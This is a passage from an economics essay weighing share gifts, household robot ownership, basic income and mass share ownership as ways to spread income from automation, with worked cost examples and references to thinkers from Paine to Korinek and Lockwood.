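| All shares pledged at Anthropic, including the fund | $193 billion | 4 days |

Musk promised on 19 October to give every American child one SpaceX share. In November the company agreed to add a second, newly issued share for every "currently active" account, subject to approvals (SpaceX, 2026). In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) put the two shares at about $255 per child. Families generally cannot sell them for five years or until the child's account matures, whichever comes first. The new shares reduce existing shareholders' stakes by about 0.5 percent. Musk keeps about 82 percent of the votes, so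 the children get income rights but almost no control.

Musk owns about 45 percent of SpaceX, worth about $780 billion at the November price. The gift would cost him about $13 billion, including his part of the dilution, which is less than 2 percent of that stake. The whole stake would cover American pay for only 18 days. Today's fortunes are too small to replace wages, so the size of the gifts is weak evidence of what owners would do if they received nearly all income.

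The fraction they give is a better guide, and it is more favourable. Musk has said he will give every child another share each year. At the November price, that would cost about $9 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what his stake would earn at a 5 percent return. Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* that Shotwell gave about a fifth of the ordinary shares she owns or has an option to buy. If all owners gave as much of their income every year, and the economy grew as fast as optimists expect, the total could replace today's wages.

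But owners choose who benefits and can change their minds. Neither Musk nor SpaceX has explained how the annual gift would work, or whether accounts that parents have not yet claimed will qualify. The government opened more than 60 million of the nearly 70 million accounts automatically. The gifts to children give nothing to adults who lose their jobs or to anyone abroad. Their value is also uncertain, since a SpaceX share fell from $165 when Shotwell made her pledge in July to $127 in late November. The gifts may not be purely voluntary, since President Trump said in July that he expected Musk to donate SpaceX stock.

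In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, sets out a plan, subject to stockholders' approval, to put 5 percent of its shares into a fund. Under the plan, the board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic mentions the effects of AI on workers as one possible use. Anthropic's co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that these commitments add up to roughly 20 percent of the company.

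The fund's 5 percent is worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation in 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic*. If the company became ten times as valuable, and the board approved an addition to the fund each time its value rose another 50 percent, the fund would hold 15 percent, worth about $1.4 trillion. At a 5 percent return it could pay out $72 billion a year, less than half a percent of today's American wage bill. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public has no legal claim on the money and no vote on how to spend it.

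The Giving Pledge has a longer record. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and its signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral and has no legal force. A 2025 review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American research group, found that 32 of the original American signers were still billionaires and that their combined wealth had grown 166 percent after inflation. Of 22 signers who had died, 8 had kept the promise. Living signers still have time to keep it, and rising share prices make a fortune hard to give away quickly, but so far these donors have mostly grown richer.

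Much of their giving also went to private foundations, which can invest the money and under American law must spend only 5 percent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become almost meaningless if automation pushes returns far above it. A foundation that earned 20 percent and spent 5 would grow by about 15 percent a year and become one of the large owners itself.

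## The case for cheap personal machines

People who live on gifts have no say in whether the gifts continue. A household with a capable machine of its own would depend less on donors, employers and officials. For this reason, some writers wanted farms, workshops and tools spread among many small owners long before useful robots existed. People who now propose a robot for every household repeat many of their arguments.

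### Property or security

In *The Servile State* (1912), Hilaire Belloc argued that a society cannot last if a few people own the land and capital while everyone else is legally free but lives on wages that may be too low or may stop. He thought only three stable arrangements could replace it. Public officials could control all land and capital. Most citizens could own some of each, which he called the Distributive State. Or the law could force people without property to work for the owners in return for a secure living, which he called the servile state.

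Belloc expected the servile state to come about because owners would keep their property and workers would welcome the security. According to The Distributist Review, the journal of the movement that grew out of his ideas, he thought English socialists would probably settle for a secure income for workers and leave ownership unchanged.

A basic income is not servile by Belloc's definition, because it forces nobody to work, and owners would have no reason to force anyone once machines did everything. But Belloc also thought that a free man differs from a slave because he can bargain by refusing to work. Full automation would weaken Belloc's prediction of forced labour but strengthen this part of his argument for property, because people with only labour to sell would lose that bargaining power.

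Belloc's friend G. K. Chesterton (1926) applied the idea to machines in *The Outline of Sanity*. He preferred machines that one person could control. If a machine was too big for one family, he wanted the members of a small local guild to own it and divide the profits. He saw the small Ford car as evidence against the assumption, held by many of his contemporaries, that the future would be collective. The railway had carried people together on fixed routes, and the car was letting them travel separately and choose their own routes again. He granted that if every man were master of his own machine, a great part of the problem would disappear. He thought cheap electricity from a central plant would help small workshops too, but he called relying on it "a real dependence" and a flaw in any complete scheme of independence.

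Chesterton also wanted some people to live mainly on what they produced, without selling it. He thought a peasant who ate his own crops was in a more practical position than one who had to find buyers.

### Tools that serve the user

Mohandas Gandhi wanted small machines in Indian homes so that peasants could earn money there. In the remarks collected as *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, he said that millions of peasants had nothing to do for at least four months of the year. They could be paid for spinning at home, but textile mills took that work away. In 1919 he wished for "such beautiful little mills in every home", meaning spinning wheels and handlooms. He also praised the Singer sewing machine, because its inventor had wanted to spare his wife tedious work.

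He might not have welcomed a household robot. In 1946 he said he opposed machines that replace human or animal labour when they could supplement it, and a robot that can do any job replaces labour completely. Part of his objection was that displaced workers starved while a few owners grew rich, which would not follow if the workers owned the robots. But he also feared machines would let people's abilities waste away, and owning the robot would not prevent that.

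The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, shared this second worry. He wanted tools for people "to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them". He called a tool convivial if anybody could use it easily, as often or as seldom as they liked, for a purpose they chose. He observed that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families do but no say in how anything is made or used. Illich thought having enough was only part of what people need.

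He also doubted that legal ownership settles who is in control, since managers can hold the power whatever the owners believe. The technology commentator Steve Sammartino makes a similar point about software in *The most important thing about your Robot*. People could once open up a car and alter it, but buyers only license the software in a modern device. Sammartino calls the owners of a household robot "digital tenants" if its maker can restrict what it does, raise the subscription or switch it off. He wants laws that let people modify and reprogram the machines they buy. Without such laws, a household could own a robot but have few of the control rights that make ownership worthwhile.

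### A printer that prints printers

In *Wealth Without Money*, the engineer Adrian Bowyer (2004) proposed a machine cheap enough for anyone because it could copy most of itself. His RepRap was a 3D printer, which builds objects from plastic layer by layer. It would print all its parts except a few standard ones, such as screws, motors and electronic chips, and a person would assemble the copy. Bowyer agreed with Marx that workers are poor because they own no means of production, but he thought revolution was a disastrous remedy. With RepRap, workers could acquire the means of production by copying the machine for their friends.

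The first machine might be expensive, but each copy would need only materials and somebody's time. Bowyer compared the printer with a factory machine that moulds 10,000 plastic combs an hour. If every printer made one comb and one copy of itself each day, there would be 262,144 printers after 18 days, and together they would make more combs a day than the factory machine. After about a month there would be a printer for everybody on Earth. He conceded that raw materials might limit this growth, and suggested that people could grow maize on a few tens of square metres and turn its starch into plastic.

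Part of this happened. According to Core77's *Cloning the clone*, Bowyer's team produced a working copy, which then produced a copy of its own. Because he published the designs, other people improved them, and HackSpace magazine's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer* credits the project with making 3D printing larger, more advanced and more open. But Free Software Magazine's *RepRap, the replicating machine* points out that owners still had to buy the electronics and the raw materials.

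Most households still buy their combs. A factory comb costs very little, while someone with a printer has to buy plastic, find a design and fix the printer when it jams. RepRap suggests that an open design can make a machine cheap, but also that owning a cheap machine doesn't let people do without factories. A capable robot would remove some of this work, since it could assemble copies of itself and repair the printer, but it would still need chips and motors.

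### Hiring out a robot

A robot could support its owner by working for the household or by earning money from other people. Will Hansmann's *Can Capitalism Survive the Robot Age?* relies on the second. The US government would cover 30 to 40 percent of the price of a robot for individual buyers through a tax credit, which even families who owe no tax would receive. Banks would lend the rest, with the robot as security. The government would also phase out accelerated depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment early, so that firms would find it cheaper to lease robots from households than to own them. Online marketplaces would find work for the robots and arrange repairs and insurance for a fee.

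Hansmann gives the example of a warehouse robot that works 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour. It brings in $60,000 a year, of which the owner might keep about $25,000 after maintenance and fees. He suggests trying the credit on 10,000 robots and ending it after five years if ownership has not spread.

An owner could not go on earning $25,000 if anyone could buy the same robot. Suppose it costs $20,000. It would pay for itself in under ten months, so warehouse companies would buy their own, and families with savings would buy several. Each additional robot would push the hire price down until robots were no better than other investments. If the normal return is 10 percent a year and a robot lasts five years, the yearly hire charge would settle at about this level:

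| What the hire charge must cover | Per year |
|---|---|
| Wear ($20,000 over five years) | $4,000 |
| Repairs, power and fees (assumed) | $2,000 |
| Normal return (10% of $20,000) | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$8,000** |

If the robot works 4,000 hours a year, or 11 hours a day, this comes to $2 an hour. The World Economic Forum's *We should let the robots take our jobs* (2017) quotes a forecast that the running cost of a welding robot could also fall to about $2 an hour. The owner has $2,000 a year to live on.

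Cheaper robots would make this worse for anyone hoping to live on the rent. If the price fell to $5,000, the normal return of 10 percent would be $500 a year. A household that wanted $40,000 a year would need $400,000 worth of robots, whether twenty at $20,000 or eighty at $5,000. Returns might rise under full automation, but even at 20 percent a $20,000 robot would earn only $4,000 a year. These sums would buy more than they do now, because the same competition would lower the price of whatever robots make.

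A person with one robot would also own much less than an equal share of all robots. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Most Ridiculous Lie* reports Musk's prediction that everyone will want a personal robot and that industry will use many more per person. If industry had fifty robots per person, one robot would be about 2 percent of an equal share.

Early owners could earn more while robots were scarce. But the makers would know how much a robot could earn its owner, and could charge far more than $20,000 for it until rivals caught up.

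The tax credit is still worth having as a gift, since a 35 percent credit on a $20,000 robot gives the buyer $7,000. Hansmann would cap the credit for each taxpayer. If firms still had to buy some robots at full price, the rent they paid families would stay high enough for families to keep the whole benefit. If families with credits could supply all the robots firms needed, competition would lower the rent, and the benefit would go to the firms and their customers.

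Hansmann himself calls a basic income "non-negotiable" for people who can't or don't want to own capital. A robot is an awkward investment for people who only want income, since it can break down or stand idle. In *Our work here is done*, Stian Westlake (2014) thought the simplest way to give everyone a stake in robots was through pension funds that own shares in the companies using them.

### Licences that make robots scarce

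*Robot Operation License (alternative to UBI)*, a proposal on the futurist website 2050.earth, would avoid the low hire price by limiting the number of robots. Every person would receive the same number of licences, say five, and each robot would need one. Someone with a self-driving car and a cleaning robot would use two and could rent out the other three. A company opening a factory with 1,000 robots would have to rent 1,000 licences from people with spares.

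Like cab licences, these would earn rent only if they were scarce. Three hundred million people with five licences each would have 1.5 billion. If the country needed only a billion robots, half a billion licences would be spare and the price would fall to almost nothing. To give people a worthwhile income, the government would have to issue fewer licences than firms wanted, which would leave some useful robots unused.

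The website's proposal presents the licences as a business transaction that needs no public money. But companies would pay for them and pass on part of the cost in prices, much as they would with a robot tax whose revenue the government shared out equally. Companies would also try to use fewer licences, for instance by building one large machine in place of ten small ones. The proposal would count any machine or software that acts without direct human input as a robot, a rule so broad that inspectors would struggle to decide whether a program was one robot or a thousand.

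People could not sell their licences, so a few investors could not buy them all. But licence holders could rent them out for ten years at a time, and anyone who took ten years' rent in advance and spent it would be nearly as badly off as if they had sold.

### Patents and the price of a robot

The economist Dean Baker thinks governments already create scarcity of this kind, and that it benefits the wrong people. Writing for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, Baker (2020) argued that robot owners would get rich from patents and copyrights, which let their holders stop other people making copies, and not from steel and motors. Without those protections, robots would be cheap, "like washing machines", and little income would move from workers to robot owners. In slides from a 2018 talk, *Is Intellectual Property the Root of all Evil?*, Baker estimated that possibly more than $1 trillion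 a year, or 5 percent of American GDP, is at stake in such protection.

Baker accepts that abolishing these protections overnight would be extreme, since drug companies would stop paying for research that anybody could copy. He suggests weaker protection and more public funding of research.

His argument partly supports the case for personal machines, because a family could more easily afford a robot whose price included no monopoly profit. It also means that the robot would not earn much, just as a home washing machine saves hours of work every week but doesn't provide a living.

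Weaker patents would also leave most capital income untouched. Close to half of the income in American business goes to capital, far more than Baker's 5 percent of GDP, and factories, land and data centres would still earn their normal return without patents. AI companies may not need patents either, because they can keep their best models on their own computers and charge for access. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI. They find that displaced workers' real wages may fall when AI is cheap enough to replace them, and fall again if a supplier with market power later raises the price. The owner of a household robot that relied on such a supplier for its intelligence would be exposed to the same price rise.

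### Working for the household

If hiring out one robot earns little, the better argument for owning it is that it can work at home. alby13's 2025 blog post *Robot UBI*, written with the help of AI, proposes that the government give every household a general-purpose robot instead of cash. The robot would cook, clean, do the laundry and help look after children and elderly relatives. The post argues that many parents and carers are shorter of time than of money.

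Suppose the robot does 1,000 hours of housework and repairs a year. Paying a person $20 an hour for this would cost $20,000. If robots could be hired for $2 an hour, a family without one could get the same work for $2,000, which would be cheaper than buying a robot and leaving it idle most of the day. Most of the benefit comes from robots being cheap, so households that own none would share it.

Owning a robot, like owning a home, gives a family some security when its income stops. A family that has paid off its house still has somewhere to live in a month with no income, while a tenant still owes rent. A family with a paid-off robot could keep using it to cook, mend and grow vegetables after a lost job or a cut in benefits. It would also pay no marketplace fee, and governments seldom tax the work that households do for themselves. These benefits matter more when people's other income is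 less secure, so personal machines look best as insurance alongside a dividend or a basic income.

The blog post concedes that giving robots is more paternalistic than giving money, because it assumes that everybody mainly needs relief from housework. A student living in one room might prefer $20,000 in cash. Letting recipients sell their robots would turn the scheme into a cash grant minus the dealer's cut, while banning sales would leave some people with a machine they don't want. The post also warns that a robot with cameras and microphones could let a company, a government or a hacker spy on the home, and that paid cleaners and carers would lose their jobs.

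### Land, energy and materials

A robot can cook dinner only if somebody supplies the food, and it can grow the food only if the household has land. Belloc counted land among the means of production for this reason. Suppose a family spends $40,000 a year, with $16,000 going to land, energy and raw materials and $24,000 to the work of people and machines. If robots made all that work 90 percent cheaper, the family would still need $18,400, and the $2,000 that one robot earns would cover about a ninth of it. The price of land might even rise, because people who spent less on goods could bid more for good locations.

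Oliver Bendel, a professor at a Swiss business school, proposes in *Are Robot Tax, Basic Income or Basic Property Solutions* (2019) that everybody receive a scarce asset, either a plot of land or a building, at birth or on coming of age. He calls this unconditional basic property, and thinks people might resist it less than a basic income once they saw that the powerful had divided up the earth before they were born. A government would have to expropriate present owners or set aside empty land, much of which is desert, swamp, virgin forest or mountain.

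Bendel also mentions requiring industry to give every citizen a service robot. He doubts this would make sense, since the robots would be like an additional population that needs its own space and resources.

Cheap robots would ease some of these shortages. They could put up solar panels, sort scrap and work land too poor for a human to farm profitably. Remote land would also become more useful if people no longer had to live near a job, so a household willing to move might get by on much less. None of this would help people who wanted to stay near their families in a crowded city.

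### What the owners would have to be like

Distributists assume that people want independence enough to accept some trouble for it. Belloc was not confident of this. He thought the English poor had kept the instinct of ownership but lost all experience of it, and would accept any change that made their wages higher and safer. Chesterton proposed creating small owners first, by any available means, and trusting that the experience of ownership would change what people wanted. This is hard to test in advance, and a government would have to spend a great deal of money before finding out whether he was right.

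Owners would also have to run their machines well. Sergio Mendoza (2025), in *Intelligent Robots Won't Make Everyone Wealthy*, points out that most cars do much the same job, so a better car doesn't make its driver rich. But he expects an advanced robot directed by a skilled person to produce far more than a basic one directed by someone with few skills, so the gap in wealth would grow even if everybody owned a robot. However, an intelligent robot could find its own work and arrange its own repairs, so the owner's skill might matter less. Rich households could still afford better robots and more of them, and firms with large fleets may get more hours of work out of each robot.

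Finally, people would have to keep their machines. Bendel considers letting them sell their basic property and notes that anyone who lost it would be no worse off than people are today. He also describes a stricter version, "basic possession", which a person would hold for life and could sublet but not sell or leave to heirs.

A ban on selling would protect owners of land better than owners of robots, because robots wear out. In the example of the $20,000 robot, the owner receives $6,000 a year after repairs, power and fees, and has to save $4,000 of it to replace the robot after five years. A household that spends the whole $6,000 will live better for those five years but then have no machine.

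## The case for a universal basic income

Supporters of a universal basic income would leave the machines with whoever runs them best and give everyone a monthly payment. People would not have to save for a robot or repair one.

### A share of what nobody earned

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the political writer Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. A farmer who cleared a field owned the improvement, but he owed the community rent for the ground beneath it. Paine wanted to collect that rent through a 10 percent tax on inheritances and use it to pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year after the age of 50. Only the pension resembles a basic income, since the grant at 21 is closer to universal basic capital.

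The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the best-known modern case in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). Someone with no money may be legally free to study, start a business or leave a cruel employer, but cannot afford to. Van Parijs calls having both the right and the means "real freedom", and thinks a just society would pay everyone the highest basic income it could sustain.

The usual objection is that people who would rather surf all day would live off people who work. Van Parijs answers that workers also hold things they didn't earn, including inheritances and good jobs, which are scarce and pay more than employers would need to offer to fill them. The surfer leaves his share of those jobs to others, and the basic income compensates him. This answer depends on the claim that much of today's pay is rent. Whether that claim is true would matter less under full automation, because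 the surfer would be living off machines.

*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a public statement with more than 1,000 signers, applies Paine's reasoning to AI. The signers include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They argue that everyone has a right to a dividend because AI companies trained their systems on what everyone wrote, drew and recorded, and built on taxpayer-funded research. They promise to put some of their earnings from AI into cash programmes and to campaign for a basic income.

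Owners could reply that Paine let farmers keep the value of their improvements to the land, and that chips and software are mostly improvements. The case for a dividend also extends beyond any one country, because people in Kenya and Indonesia wrote some of the training data too. A dividend for Americans alone would leave out most of the people with a claim to it.

### Why cash

Cash suits people who have no use for a household robot, and recipients don't have to find work for a machine or judge an investment. The robots can stay in fleets that run day and night.

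Recipients don't have to prove anything either. Suppose a law firm stops hiring graduates because software does the junior work. It has laid nobody off, so no official could say which graduates deserve compensation. An unconditional payment reaches all of them, along with parents and carers who were never paid for their work.

People who want to own capital could buy it with a basic income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the choice between giving people income and giving them capital to the old argument over giving poor people cash or food stamps. Recipients could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or no capital. Trammell and Ho also give reasons for a government to hand out capital directly, among them that people may save too little and that a large fund can invest more cheaply.

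### What AI leaders propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats basic income as a remedy if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. He writes that a large part of the workforce would then probably need long-term income support. He suggests funding this by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to supply the tax base. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting with training grants and wage insurance at about 5 percent unemployment and moving to larger unemployment benefits at 10 percent. It includes basic income only for unprecedented unemployment, as one option among several.

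Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and says people will have "no need to save money" (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). A basic income set as a fixed percentage of national income would become a high one if the economy grew enormously. But Musk has been vague about who would pay. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, describes Musk's plan as government cheques "funded somehow".

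Knight reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and wants citizens to hold a stake in AI as well.

### What it would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would have a gross cost of $3.2 trillion a year, about 10 percent of the country's total income of $32 trillion. Most of the money would go back to the people who paid it. This assumes that a flat tax of about 10 percent on all income covers the bill, and that the poorest half of adults receive a fifth of all income and the richest tenth receive 35 percent.

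| Adults | Average income | New tax | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | $47,000 | $4,800 | $12,000 | +$7,200 |
| Next 40 percent | $133,000 | $13,500 | $12,000 | −$1,500 |
| Richest tenth | $415,000 | $42,000 | $12,000 | −$30,000 |

The averages look high because total income includes employers' health contributions and profits that companies keep. The net cost is the money that moves from richer groups to the poorest half, about $1 trillion, or 3 percent of total income.

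The net cost better measures how much the rich would give up, but the gross cost sets the tax rate, and everyone would keep about 10 cents less of each extra dollar they earned. A government could lower the rate by ending benefits that the payment replaces, but then some of the poorest people would gain much less than $7,200.

The payment would also be far below the $59,000 per adult that employers now spend on pay and benefits. If automation tripled total income, the same 10 percent tax would fund $36,000 a year for each adult.

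### Which taxes still work when wages shrink

Suppose a government can collect at most 60 percent of wages before people give up working or hide their earnings. It can then raise 30 percent of national income if wages are half of that income, but only 3 percent if wages are 5 percent of it.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes should replace those on pay. They consider two stages. In the first, people have stopped producing but still do most of the consuming. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous AI as capable as people, also consumes a growing share of output.

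| Economy | Tax on pay | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Machines produce, people consume | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| AI systems produce and absorb much of the output | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

They favour consumption taxes in the middle period because these do not discourage saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If its owner saves the money for a year at 5 percent, she has $105, which buys $84 worth. Her return is still 5 percent, whereas a 20 percent tax on capital income would cut it to 4 percent. Someone living on inherited wealth also pays the sales tax whenever she spends.

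American households spend roughly two thirds of total income, so a consumption tax of about 15 percent could fund the $1,000 a month. Recipients would pay it too, so their $12,000 a year would buy only what $10,400 buys now. Owners would pay nothing on reinvested profits until they spent them. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax aimed at capital. Korinek and Lockwood, however, see only a supporting role for capital taxes until AI systems absorb much of the output.

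In that later economy, data centres might spend their earnings on more data centres, leaving little consumer spending for a government to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. If the machines were worth $100 trillion, the tax would raise $4 trillion a year, or nearly $15,000 for each American adult.

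Korinek and Lockwood would save taxes on robots and computing power for this later economy, because imposing them earlier would discourage useful investment. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies count to measure use, could work sooner if it applied only to consumers. Growiec and colleagues expect this tax to raise less over time because software's share of income would fall towards zero.

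Economic rent is easier to tax without doing harm than other income. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) presents a model in which a basic income is easier to fund when a few firms control most advanced AI, because they collect more rent. Price competition shrinks that rent, so the competition that would make household robots cheap would also leave governments less to tax, although each payment would buy more.

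### Owners who can leave

A country that taxes machines may drive them abroad. Suppose 100 machines earn $10 a day each, and one country taxes that income at 40 percent while its neighbours don't tax it. If the machines still need workers, only some will leave. Those that remain have more workers each and earn more, so machines stop leaving once each one earns $16.67, or $10 after tax. With the numbers used earlier for machines that complement workers, about 64 would remain. The workers' income would fall from $2,000 a day to about $1,470, and the tax would raise about $425. Even if the workers received all of that revenue, they would be worse off than without the tax.

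Under full automation, moving some machines abroad would not raise the earnings of those left behind. A robot that needs no workers can earn $10 in any country with land and power, so owners would keep moving machines until the tax base was gone. Growiec and colleagues therefore think a basic income would probably need international coordination.

Moving machines abroad costs money, and a data centre takes years to replace. Governments could also tax land, which cannot move, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. A consumption tax is charged where the customer is, so a company would owe it wherever its robots were. But if both the machines and their owners had left, the government would be taxing its citizens' basic income to pay for it.

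### Tying the payment to capital income

A basic income fixed in dollars would shrink as a share of average income as the economy grew, even if the government never cut it. If the economy grew 12 percent a year, average income would be almost ten times as high after twenty years, and a payment that began at 10 percent of average income would be worth about 1 percent. Adjusting the payment for inflation would preserve what it buys, but recipients would still fall further behind. Linking it to average wages, as many governments do with pensions, would be worse, because the payment would fall as wages did.

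Growiec and colleagues recommend linking the basic income to total capital income. If owners received 47 percent of all income, as they now do in American business, the $1,000 a month would take about 21 percent of what they receive. If their share rose to 80 percent and the government kept paying out the same fraction of it, the basic income would grow from 10 to 17 percent of national income without any new law. But profits fall in recessions, so the government would need a reserve to keep payments steady.

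Growiec and colleagues also point out that an equal payment does not change the gap in dollars between any two people. Only the tax that funds the payment narrows the gap, so the choice of tax matters as much as the amount paid.

### Permits for robots and computing power

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, has a plan to collect the money before anyone builds the machines. Its *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards AI that is smarter than people. The agreement later limits robots as well as chips. Governments confine AI-run industry to monitored zones, cap the growth of robots and computing power, and auction tradable permits to build them.

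The cap creates rent by keeping robots scarce. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make but would earn its owner $220,000 over its life, after allowing for a normal return. Firms would then bid up to $200,000 for a permit to build one. The AI Futures Project's figure for 2032 is about $200,000 per permit, with 80 million robots allowed in the United States.

The government would pay most of the proceeds to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, each adult would receive $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults elsewhere, except in China, would receive an average of $1,200 a year at first. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, write that only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37.

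The 2032 figure is consistent with the permit price. Paying every adult $45,000 would cost about $12 trillion. If the cap quadrupled in a year to 80 million, the roughly 60 million new permits would raise that much at $200,000 each, before counting any sales of computing permits. The later figures are harder to believe. The dividend would rise 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while output, growing a little over 80 percent a year, would rise about sixfold. The dividend's share of national income would therefore have to nearly quadruple.

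Growiec and colleagues consider the AI Futures Project's permit scheme equivalent to a capital tax that pays for a basic income. Ownership stays concentrated, and the payment rises with income from the machines. But firms would find permits harder to evade than a tax, because they would have to pay before building anything. Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing robots early is weaker here, because the project wants to slow construction for safety.

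The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already has. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer expects AI to cause a large shock to jobs by about 2031 if governments do nothing, a year before the plan's robot cap and dividend would begin.

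### Firms would still automate

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that a basic income would not slow layoffs. In its model, workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers reduces its rivals' sales.

Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. A firm that automates the task saves $70. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. People in this economy spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that automated loses only $3.50 of that, and its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

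Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A firm that considers only its own profit will keep automating until the next task would cost an extra $66.50 to convert. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop at $35. Competition therefore makes them automate almost twice as much as would maximize their combined profits, and both owners and workers end up poorer.

A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount however many people it lays off. Automating still saves the firm $70 and costs it $3.50 in sales, so the firm makes the same choice. A tax on profits doesn't change that choice, because the most profitable option before the tax is still the most profitable after it. In the model, only a tax of $31.50 on each automated task would reduce automation to the level that is best for firms jointly.

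Many supporters of a basic income would not see this as a fault. They want machines to take over the work, and discouraging automation would shrink the income they hope to share. The model also leaves out the value of free time to people who stop working. In its simplest version, owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners narrows the gap but does not close it under realistic assumptions.

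The result is more troubling while most people still need wages. Someone who loses a $60,000 job and receives $12,000 is much worse off, and some of these layoffs would not raise total profits. A government might want an automation tax or wage insurance alongside a basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas limit their finding to payments that do not vary with the number of displaced workers. A payment linked to profits would work more like the profit-sharing they also model, which makes firms somewhat more cautious about layoffs.

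### What recipients, voters and owners would have to be like

Supporters assume that people can live well on money they did not work for. Growiec and colleagues report that cash trials have generally improved well-being and had small effects on work, but no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income. Amodei thinks meaning and purpose matter even more than income, and that no policy can provide them directly.

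Voters and owners would also have to keep supporting the payment. Trammell and Ho observe that rich countries already support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value, so such generosity can last. But workers pay much of the tax that funds this support, and many of them expect to be old one day. Under full automation, owners would pay nearly all the tax and might never expect to need the payment. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits.

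Musk's advice about saving works only if the basic income is always paid. Anyone who followed it would have no savings to fall back on if a government cut the payments.

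## The case for giving everyone shares in the machines

People who live on dividends from their own shares would keep the shares even if a government cut its payments. For this reason, some writers would leave production to large firms and spread ownership of those firms across the whole population. They disagree about how people should get the shares, who should hold them and who should cast the votes that come with them.

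### Shares bought with borrowed money

In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler estimated that capital produced about 90 percent of American output, while workers received about 70 percent of the income. They thought unions and taxes were giving workers income that capital had produced. Few economists accept the estimate, because a truck and its driver deliver goods together, and nobody can separate the truck's contribution from the driver's. But if trucks drove themselves, people could earn money from deliveries only by owning a share of the trucks.

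Kelso and Adler wanted to spread share ownership without taking shares away from anyone. Rich people often buy assets with loans and repay the loans from what the assets earn, and Kelso wanted everyone to be able to do the same. Suppose a family borrows $10,000 at 5 percent interest to buy newly issued shares, and the shares pay $1,000 a year. If all the dividends go towards the loan, the family will own the shares outright after about 14 years without having saved anything. If the shares pay only $400 a year, the dividends won't cover the $500 of interest, and the debt will grow. In *The New Capitalists* (1961), Kelso and Adler proposed insuring lenders against losses on these loans. Kelso also wanted established companies to pay out nearly all their profits, since a family can't repay a loan with profits that the company keeps.

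In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976), James Albus, an engineer who worked on robots at the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed that the government borrow from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, through a National Mutual Fund. The fund would buy shares in private industry and pay the profits to every adult. So much new spending on factories could push up prices before the factories made anything, so he also proposed withholding part of people's income and giving them five-year savings bonds in return.

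A fund that borrows can pay out only what is left after interest. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 5 percent, it would have $10 billion a year to distribute, or $37 for each American adult. If automated industry earned 15 percent, the payment would rise to about $400. Albus's plan therefore works only if automation is very profitable and lenders don't charge a matching rate.

### Income without control

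The British economist James Meade worried about automation a decade before Albus. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined a country where a few people owned highly automated industries that needed few workers. Everyone else would crowd into badly paid service jobs as "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". Meade thought that high minimum wages would leave many of them without work, and that taxes heavy enough to equalise incomes would discourage effort and investment. He preferred to spread ownership of property more widely.

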